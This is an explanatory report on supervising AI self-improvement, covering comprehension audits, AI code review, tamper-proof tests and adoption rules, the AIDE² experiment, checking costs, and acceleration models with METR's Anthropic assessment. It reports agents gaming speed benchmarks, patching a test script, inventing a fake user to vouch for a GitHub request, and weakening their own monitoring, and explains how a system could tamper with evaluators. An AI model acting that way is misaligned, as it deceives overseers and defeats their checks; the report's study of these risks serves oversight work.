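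5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands it. Repeated failures cost the unit its right to release anything.
6. The company and its auditors look for trends across the audits and revise the grading.

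For each important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field can't do that yet.

The paper gives an invented example of such a meeting. A team has built software that tries out many training settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A crashed run could have beaten a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether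 this has ever happened. The team fails despite its perfect review records.

In another invented case, an engineer doesn't know why a test result jumped, but can list the likely causes and explain the decision to move on. The engineer's team passes because the audit tests whether people understand what they did and recognize what they don't know. It leaves the quality of their scientific judgement for others to assess.

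A company wouldn't have to audit much of its work to detect a widespread problem. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail and the auditors pick $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Rarer failures need many more audits:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
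|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that an audit always exposes a team that doesn't understand its work. If auditors noticed only half of such cases, the chance of catching the problem with 17 audits would fall from 99% to 90%. Passing all 17 also wouldn't rule out rarer gaps. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would miss them all about 42% of the time. The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, and would probably miss a single harmful change among thousands.

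### Doubts about the audits

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, very little for a leading AI company. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting gaps. The pilot could test for this by including a few people who had never worked on the project they were defending and checking that they fail.

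The auditors might also depend on the companies they judge. There are few leading AI developers, so an auditor that annoyed one could lose much of its business or access. For instance, Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's report on its research. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires outside audits and bars companies from picking their own auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

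Teams might cram for the meeting or get answers from AI. The short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder, and auditors would also look for records made during the work. Shen and Tamkin's early trials show that the temptation to use AI can be strong. In the first, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next, after stricter warnings. Those were paid strangers working online, and cheating would be harder in a live conversation with an expert. Cramming is less harmful than it sounds, since a team that crams successfully does come to understand its work, though only after approving it.

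Competitive pressure is probably the most serious difficulty. A failed audit could delay a release worth a great deal of money, and a company could lower its standard for "adequate understanding" a little each time. Bodkin and colleagues rely on public reporting and, eventually, on rules that apply to every developer. Without such rules, the companies that most need the audits would have the strongest reasons to make them easy to pass.

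### AI reviewers

If people can't keep up with the reading, perhaps AI can do it for them. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it joins the company's code. Anthropic checked past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Highly skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching them would be an improvement.

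The result supports adding AI review to human review more than it supports replacing human reviewers. Anthropic tested Claude on bugs that people had missed, so the test doesn't measure how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch.

If each line of code were as likely to cause an incident as before, eight times as much code would cause eight times as many incidents. A reviewer that caught a third of the bugs would still leave more than five times as many incidents as before. To keep incidents at the earlier level, it would have to catch seven eighths of the bugs. Claude's code and its reviewing are both improving, so the real figures may be better, but catching a third of the bugs is not yet enough to make up for people reading much less.

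Incidents on a public website are also relatively easy to notice, whereas a flaw in an experiment or a training recipe might never cause a crash. The company might have to retrain a model to remove such a flaw. If copies of the same model write and review the code, they may miss the same errors. Some developers try to catch deliberate misbehaviour by reading the reasoning models write out as they work. But OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

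Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. This standard seems too strict for ordinary bugs, since nobody has proved human review adequate either, and AI may soon be better at finding such bugs. But a person who knows only that an AI reviewer approved a change has no independent reason to refuse it. They are trusting one AI system's judgement of another's work, and couldn't tell if both were wrong.

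AI could instead help people understand the work. The programmer Simon Willison says developers take on "cognitive debt" when AI-assisted work moves too fast for them to keep an accurate picture of their software. Willison (2026) quotes a rule from the programmer Geoffrey Litt, "Understand to participate", meaning that people should know the code well enough to keep contributing to it. Shen and Tamkin's highest scorers did something like this by having the assistant write the code and then asking it how the code worked. An agent could explain the few changes that matter most and answer questions until the reviewer was satisfied.

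People would have time to understand only a small part of what agents produce before approving it. For the rest, a company would have to rely on automated reviewers and tests, which are useful only if the agents being checked can't tamper with them.

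## Tests and permissions the improving system cannot change

If people can't read most of what agents produce, they could instead control how the company judges it. On this view, people don't have to watch each step of an AI system's self-improvement, as long as they control the evaluator and decide what the system may change. Similarly, students can study however they like, but they can't write the exam, see the answers beforehand or choose the pass mark.

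Stated exactly, the condition is that the system may change its code, its training data or its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but not the test that judges the change, the hidden data behind that test, or the rule for adopting the change. If $s$ is the current system, $s'$ is a proposed replacement and $E$ is the score on the hidden data, a simple adoption rule is

$$\text{replace } s \text{ with } s' \text{ only if } E(s') > E(s)$$

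The system supplies $s'$ and people control everything else, but one gap is enough to defeat this arrangement. Suppose a company wants a model that does better on long programming jobs. A system that could edit the test might remove the hardest jobs, and one that could read the hidden jobs might train on their solutions. If it could edit the rule for accepting $s'$, it wouldn't need a higher score. The company also has to enforce these limits through access rights, not only through a written policy.

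In its April alignment project, Anthropic met part of this condition by keeping the answers out of the agents' workspace and having a separate service return their scores.

### Stronger and weaker evaluators

Protecting a test from tampering doesn't make its verdicts correct. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability:

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
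|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Proof checkers, type systems in programming languages | Works only where someone can state the requirement exactly |
| Running the work | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | Work can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Trained judge | An AI model that grades another's work | Limited by the judge's own ability, and systems can learn to please it |
| The model's view of itself | Its confidence, or agreement among its own answers | The cheapest to produce and the easiest to game |

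A sound proof checker won't accept a false proof, even if a system submits a million attempts. AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, according to research the survey cites, but they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. If a system optimises hard enough against such a judge, the true quality of its work rises for a while and then falls, while the judge's scores keep rising.

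Self-assessment does worst. In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly just rewording their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round made the amount of new information rise again.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes where the evaluators are strongest. Their main examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind systems that write programs and score each one automatically. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster code and simpler chip circuits that Google used in its own AI infrastructure. They describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern may partly reflect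 what researchers can demonstrate, since without a good evaluator, nobody could prove that a system had improved.

The pattern is still plausible, because a loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, including what the evaluator scores highly by mistake. It is also a problem for anyone who wants tests to replace supervision. Evaluators are best for things like running speed and mathematical proof, and much weaker for the decisions that people most need to control, such as whether a new model is safe to use.

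How well an evaluator works also depends on what it can examine. In a study called ResearchArena, programming agents carried out research and wrote papers about it. Automated reviewers that read only the papers scored the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results showed that these scores were too high. If evaluators read only an agent's report on its own experiment, the agent has some control over the test.

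### Choosing what to test

Even a perfect evaluator measures only what someone has chosen to measure. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) gives an example from two recent programming benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which uses rewritten tasks that models can't have memorised, while Anthropic's Claude does better on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could actually merge the code. A self-improvement loop that used DeepSWE to decide which model to adopt could therefore end up with a different model from a loop that used FrontierCode, even if both benchmarks are accurate. Neither benchmark can determine which model the company should want.

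Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. The first is judging whether a given proposal is sound. An evaluator could in principle learn to do this, but models aren't yet reliable at it. When researchers tested twelve models on 1,099 proposals from conference submissions, the models were consistently too optimistic. The second problem is deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when an old one is no longer worth answering. No evaluator, even a strong one, solves this problem, because it takes the question as given. A self-improvement loop with an accurate, tamper-proof test could therefore keep getting better at something that no longer matters.

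People also cannot keep the same test forever. The Cambridge researchers report that their search stalled when they ran it for a long time with a fixed evaluation. Their alternative, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops the evaluators along with the agents. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls it "a narrow result". If this approach works at larger scale, developers will have a practical reason to let the system change its tests, even though external tests are useful for supervision because the system cannot change them.

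Letting a system question some of its own measurements may be useful. A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving the training of a 30-billion-parameter language model without human involvement, and it came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its changes were setting records on its internal test without improving its external results. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. If its designers had locked the internal test and made it the final basis for accepting changes, the system would have kept pursuing higher internal scores that didn't improve external results.

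But the system could notice the problem only because it had an outside result for comparison. It would therefore be sensible to let the system revise its working measurements while people control the final test and replace it when it stops being useful. Each replacement gives people an occasion to review what the loop has been doing, and writing the new test gives them work that requires understanding. If a company asks its agents to write the new test instead, it gives them the control it meant to keep.

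### AIDE²

In a Weco AI experiment, one agent spent eight days rewriting another. The experiment is a good trial of the external-test arrangement. Weco AI announced the system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), and published its paper in September.

Before the run, Srikanth and colleagues chose the research tasks, the budget for each, and the language models for both agents. They also fixed the hidden grade and the adoption rule. Within those limits, the editing agent could change almost anything about the research agent, including how it searched for solutions, what it remembered and which solution it submitted.

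The research agent saw a public score while working on a task, but the adoption rule used a private grade from data the agent never saw. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that lost on the private grade had beaten the current best version on the public score. A loop that used only the public score would have ranked those rewrites above it.

The separation was incomplete because the editing agent saw the private grades of earlier versions. Each grade reveals a little about the hidden data, and trying many rewrites makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If 99 rewrites were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the best would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise.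 Some of the seven gains may therefore have been due to chance.

To check for this, the researchers tried the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (average percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
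| Published research code (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting one on all four, so the gains were not just luck on the hidden data. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is clear only in the programming contests. The two are level on the research code, and the weather result comes from three attempts at a single task.

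The loop also reduced one kind of cheating without being instructed to. The researchers had the agents speed up small pieces of code that run on AI chips, and scored each piece by its speed in isolation. They then used the code to train real models. They counted a case as gaming the score if the code was faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-engineered agent in 39%.

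That is a fall from about 21 cases to 12, and the final agent's advantage over the human-engineered one is only about three cases. The researchers can't tell which rewrites caused the fall. One plausible cause is an instruction that the loop added to every request for code, reminding the model that hidden data would decide its score. The best agent still gamed nearly a third of the cases, and the researchers could tell only because they tested the code in real use.

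One change in the final agent shows how hard this condition is to meet. A scoring script for one task wrongly failed every test case whenever one crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it, which is reassuring. But the patch also means that the agent's code could affect how a test ran, even though the design depended on keeping the two separate. The same access could have allowed a worse change. The repair may also have raised the agent's score without making it better at research.

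The experiment did not settle whether an improved agent is also a better editor. A version from halfway through the run and the human-engineered agent each served as the editor for three further runs, with average final grades of 0.780 and 0.782 respectively. The runs edited by the improved agent got close to their final grades in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but three runs each are too few to tell whether this was a real advantage.

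Controlling the test did not give people an understanding of the final agents. The researchers describe these agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts matter and which are left over from earlier rewrites.

### What checking costs

Testing every proposed change can take more computation than the system's main work. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this in *The RSI Tax* for several methods that let an agent improve its instructions, stored skills or surrounding code while it works through a series of tasks. They used two language models, 105 software tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Three of the methods test each proposed change by rerunning the agent on tasks it has already done.

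| Method | Tokens spent on improvement, relative to doing the tasks | Share of those tokens spent on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 109% to 329% | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 144% to 393% | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 126% to 347% | 93.6% |

RRSI used about 1.7 times as many tokens on checking as on the tasks, and checking made up about 61% of its total. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just retesting versions it already had, compared with 182 million on the tasks.

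These figures cover only automated retesting, not human review (see "Whether people understand what they approve"), and they count tokens, not money. Nearly all the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were text that the model read, which usually costs less than text it writes. The methods also did not change the model's weights. To test a change to a training recipe, a company has to train models with and without it, which is likely to cost far more than rerunning an agent on four old tasks. Similarly, grading a rewrite at Weco cost much more than proposing one.

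Zhang, Li and Wang also tried a much simpler method. After every four tasks, the model updated a short note of lessons from its failures and used the new version immediately, without testing it. This method was at least as accurate as the three more complex ones in every setting, and it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. A company that cared only about accuracy and cost would have good reason to skip the checks.

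That would be a poor argument for skipping checks in general, because the checks in this study measured only whether the agent solved its tasks. The comparison doesn't show what unsafe changes they might have caught. The note was also limited to 2,048 tokens, about three pages, which a person could read in a few minutes. Keeping each change small enough to read is another way to make supervision practical, though it rules out the larger rewrites that Weco's loop found.

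The study also reports that between 24% and 53% of the improvement tokens in the three expensive methods went to versions that no later task used. Some of this apparent waste is expected, because a working test rejects some versions. An evaluator that never rejected anything would do better on this measure but provide no protection.

### Outside what the program can write

There is also a formal argument that a self-improving program's safeguards have to lie outside it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use a complete copy of its own source code. The paper describes a program that reads its own code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and produces a modified successor. The paper then proves that a finite series of such modifications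 can turn this program into any other.

The program can rewrite itself into versions without the original's safety rules. It can even replace the part that does the editing, by storing a new version as inactive data, switching to running that version, and then overwriting the original. So writing a rule into the source code doesn't guarantee that the rule will survive. The program can't reliably vet its own changes either, because a related theorem shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. The researchers conclude that something outside the program's "write perimeter" (everything it can change) has to enforce the rules.

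The conclusion is sound as engineering advice, but the theorem shows only that a path to an unsafe program exists, not how likely a real system is to take it. A program that edits itself to run faster might never change its safety rules.

The proof also assumes that the program has exact access to its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that today's language models have such access to their weights, which are far too large for a model to read in full. But a system doesn't need complete knowledge of itself to disable one safeguard. Permission to edit a single settings file could be enough, and developers have already reported agents that weakened their own monitoring.

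Moving the test outside the program protects it from tampering, but the theorem about judging modifications applies to outside evaluators too, since no test can cover everything an arbitrary program might do. A new version could behave well throughout the test and badly afterwards.

The researchers also say that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such outside boundary, and that a human veto is therefore structurally necessary. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it only requires the boundary to be outside the program, and a locked computer running a fixed test is also outside the program. Weco's hidden grade was automatic, and nobody had to approve the seven rewrites. The case for a human veto has to rest on the weaknesses of the tests, especially for questions like safety, where no strong evaluator exists.

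The largest omission is that the formal program can act only by rewriting itself. Real agents also write other people's software, send messages and ask for permissions. The agent that invented a second user to vouch for its request on GitHub didn't have to change its own source code. In a company where AI writes most of the code, agents may be able to change the software that runs the tests, unless someone has deliberately kept them out of it. An agent that can't edit the adoption rule can still ask an engineer to edit it, so the rule's security also depends on that engineer's judgement.

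## How quickly the loop could close

People take days or weeks to replace a test, audit a team or read a proposed change, and they won't get faster as AI does. These safeguards therefore work only if the time between successive AI systems stays long enough for people to use them. Those who expect it to become too short soon point to a theory of when self-improvement accelerates by itself, and to measurements from 2026 that may show this acceleration starting.

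### Acceleration without more chips

The theory comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They consider what happens once AI can do all the research on AI software, even if nobody adds any chips. Software here means every source of progress other than computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought paper, lists algorithms, data, the code around a model and techniques that let a model think longer before answering as examples of software.

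Better software gives the company more research labour from the same chips, because its AI researchers need less compute or become more capable. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. The quantity $r$ measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose the work done so far comes to $E$ units. Doubling that total takes another $E$ units, and afterwards the software is $2^r$ times as good. In the simplest case, research labour grows in proportion to software, so the company now works $2^r$ times as fast. The next doubling of the total needs $2E$ units, which is twice as much work. Compared with the previous doubling, it takes

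$$\frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

times as long. Progress therefore accelerates on fixed computing power only if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling of effort takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the time halves after every five doublings. If $r$ is 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. (Doublings of the software itself take 0.89 and 1.35 times as long in these two cases, but the dividing line is still 1.)

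A small difference in $r$ can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If the first doubling takes 120 days, then after ten doublings the next one takes 60 days if $r$ is 1.1 and 240 days if $r$ is 0.9. Estimating $r$ to within 0.2 is hard because it requires measuring both how good software is and all the effort that went into it. Eth and Davidson conclude from past research that the feedback loop *could* overcome diminishing returns, which is about as strong a conclusion as such data can support.

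The condition also covers only the software loop. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or helps produce more chips. Those loops could sustain progress where software alone would stall, but they depend on factories, which take a long time to build. The software loop worries people most because a company could run it inside buildings it already has.

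### Adding ten days of review

Human approval adds a delay to the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 1.2, the first doubling of research effort takes 120 days of machine work, and the loop then waits 10 days while people review the results.

| Doublings completed | Machine work for the next one | Review | Review as a share of the time | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
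| 0 | 120 days | 10 days | 8% | 1 |
| 5 | 60 days | 10 days | 14% | 64 times |
| 10 | 30 days | 10 days | 25% | About 4,100 times |
| 15 | 15 days | 10 days | 40% | About 262,000 times |
| 18 | 10 days | 10 days | 50% | About 3.2 million times |

After about 18 doublings, a little under three years from the start, review takes as long as the machine work. The fixed human step means a doubling can never take less than 10 days, so it does eventually stop the acceleration, but very late. For most of the table, review is a minor delay, and by the time it dominates, software has improved about three-million-fold. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on a fixed stock of chips.

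Allowing only ten days for each review also assumes that reviewers can check much more research every round. Each doubling of cumulative effort involves as much research as everything before it, so the amount of research in a round doubles every time. After 18 doublings, the reviewers would have 10 days to check about 262,000 times as much research as in the first round. If they instead kept reading at the same depth, the review would take 80 days after only three doublings, when the machine work would take 79. The time needed would probably fall between these two cases, because a company adopts only some of what its agents try and reviewers can ignore the rest. Still, a review that stays short enough not to slow the loop is likely to get shallower each time.

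Slower forms of supervision would fall behind sooner. After about three doublings, the machine work would take as long as an eleven-week outside assessment, which is about the length of METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn.

### People inside a nearly closed loop

The $r$ condition describes a company whose AI does all the research. Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also applies to the present, when people and AI share the work. It has four quantities:

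- Gain ($a$) is how much better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure ($\chi$) is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, integration and training into the next system.
- Difficulty ($\sigma$) is how fast further improvements become harder to find.
- Delay ($\tau$) is the time between an improvement and its effect on research.

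The first three determine whether progress feeds on itself:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

A small improvement leads to bigger ones in later rounds if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and its effect fades if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1. With a gain of 3, a difficulty of 2 and closure of 0.5, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.75. If closure rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, $\mathcal{R}$ becomes 1.2. A company might raise closure that much without a better model, for example by clearing the queue of AI-written changes waiting for a reviewer.

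Burtsev's "closure" is therefore different from a closed loop. Closure can be high with a person at every step, if people evaluate AI's contributions quickly and pass the good ones on, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system whose work keeps failing its tests. Even if a company's staff approve every change, its progress could still be driving further progress. Human involvement may address concerns about control, but it is a poor answer to concerns about speed.

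The delay limits how fast improvements can amplify but doesn't affect whether they do. However much research a company does, the growth rate can't exceed $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$. At an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.2, the effect of an improvement takes at least 3.8 delays to double, which is 1.9 years if the delay is six months and less than four months if it is one month. In this model, a compulsory testing period before each new system goes into use would slow a self-amplifying process but wouldn't make it die away.

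Burtsev runs the model with a delay of six months and several values for the gain, and measures how long AI takes to get from a human-level threshold to a superhuman one:

| Gain | Time between the two thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 53 years |
| 3 | 12 years |
| 6 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 5 months |

Nobody has measured the gain, and Burtsev chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts. The timescale comes from expert surveys and puts human-level AI in 2050 if there is no feedback. But every row begins with the same system, so the table does show that the starting point is a poor guide to what follows. In the last row, AI passes from one threshold to the other in less than the six-month delay, so a board that met once per development cycle might not meet in between.

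The model also implies that there would be no clear warning when $\mathcal{R}$ first rises above 1, because growth would speed up so slightly that it would look like ordinary progress. A company that buys a lot of chips can also make fast progress while $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, so the slope of a benchmark chart can't show whether $\mathcal{R}$ has passed 1. Finding out would require measuring, over several rounds, how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one. Even measuring one company might not be enough, because companies that share ideas, software and staff can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone.

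### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the closest anyone outside a company has come to making such measurements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for analysing the data. METR's access was unusually deep and, according to a passage from its report that Mowshowitz quotes, included test scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of AI speed-ups and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that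 METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
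|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models, which the public can't use, raised the Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

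METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. The 80% estimate is the least certain of the main numbers because METR calls it substantially uncertain and Anthropic redacted the reasons behind it. The estimate still matters a lot because a company can also speed up for a while by fixing a bad process or finding one good idea, and neither would make the next round of improvements faster in the way that AI with better research skills would.

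AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. Anthropic appears to have roughly doubled its speed while still needing its researchers, which looks a lot like Burtsev's loop with people inside it. A company may therefore go through much of an acceleration before the question of closing the loop comes up. If researchers are now the slowest part, doing without them may also add a good deal more speed.

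How much of this to believe depends on how much one trusts METR. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to estimate $r$ or $\mathcal{R}$. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR disclosed all of this, and noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

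METR's estimate is also narrower than some of the coverage suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but the estimate is about scores on well-specified tasks. Benchmarks of this kind are weighted toward the skills that developers find easiest to train. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found an acceleration on three of four measures, and those three were mostly programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

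But even METR's lowest estimate is above 1, and people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Longer tasks, and tasks without an answer key

Two weeks later, METR published evidence on public models that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

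If the trend held for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Many experiments at an AI company take a person less time than that. But a model that fails half the time still needs someone to notice the failures, and much research lacks the checkable answers that would allow automatic evaluation.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is part of the improvement loop, so people still have to write new tests if models can't write good ones. This is probably the best recent evidence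 against the idea that the loop will close soon, but it only covers present models, and models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. The argument has three steps:

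1. Training compute didn't start growing faster, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. Methods supply only part of AI progress, and they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for the uncertainty about AI's share and uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips don't increase any faster, labour has to rise by the square of that number, to between 4 and 9 times.
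3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep helping more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the speed-up of labour may need to be about 10 times.

Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, so the estimate is at least consistent with how the work feels to them, but it is far from certain. Under Redwood Research's formula, a labour speed-up of only 5.3 times would double the pace, mainly because the formula leaves out the third step. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the same formula gives a labour speed-up of 3.7 times.

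If AI that speeds up researchers tenfold helps build AI that speeds them up even more, the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the acceleration does compound. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, the next twelve months would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled every six months from there, they would bring about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubled every three months, nearly 11. METR's public figures show that the pace rose, but not how fast it is still rising.

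The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reached similar dates by several methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the team member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even under that person's model, the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November had been less than 4%.

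A superhuman AI researcher in this sense would make a closed loop possible but not certain. The company could still get better results from people and AI working together, or could keep people on to approve the AI's work. But it would no longer have the practical reason for keeping people that the bottleneck argument relies on.

The simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A more detailed model gives February 2027 when restricted to cases that match METR's figures, and a later date if it must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Most of these methods draw on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If AECI overstates recent progress, several of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. The methods also extrapolate different trends. One extends the rise in the share of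 Anthropic's work that Claude leads, which could slow sharply when only the hardest tasks remain.

### Davidson's reading

Tom Davidson accepts most of the same evidence and is less sure where it leads. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people often run together. One is that AI will soon automate all AI research, and Davidson now thinks this much more likely. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, and here the evidence moved him only moderately. He breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each one:

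| Link | Change in Davidson's view of its strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger | Labour rose further than he would have expected from two years' worth of progress |
| More labour produces more research effort overall | Slightly stronger | The pace doubled although training compute grew no faster |
| More effort produces better models | A bit stronger | Some progress in late 2025 may simply have become easier |

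The findings are hard to dismiss altogether, because someone who doubts that AI has helped Anthropic's researchers much still has to explain why progress sped up. Unless hiring or computing power for experiments also accelerated, the remaining explanation is that research effort produces more progress than people thought, which would also make a future intelligence explosion more likely.

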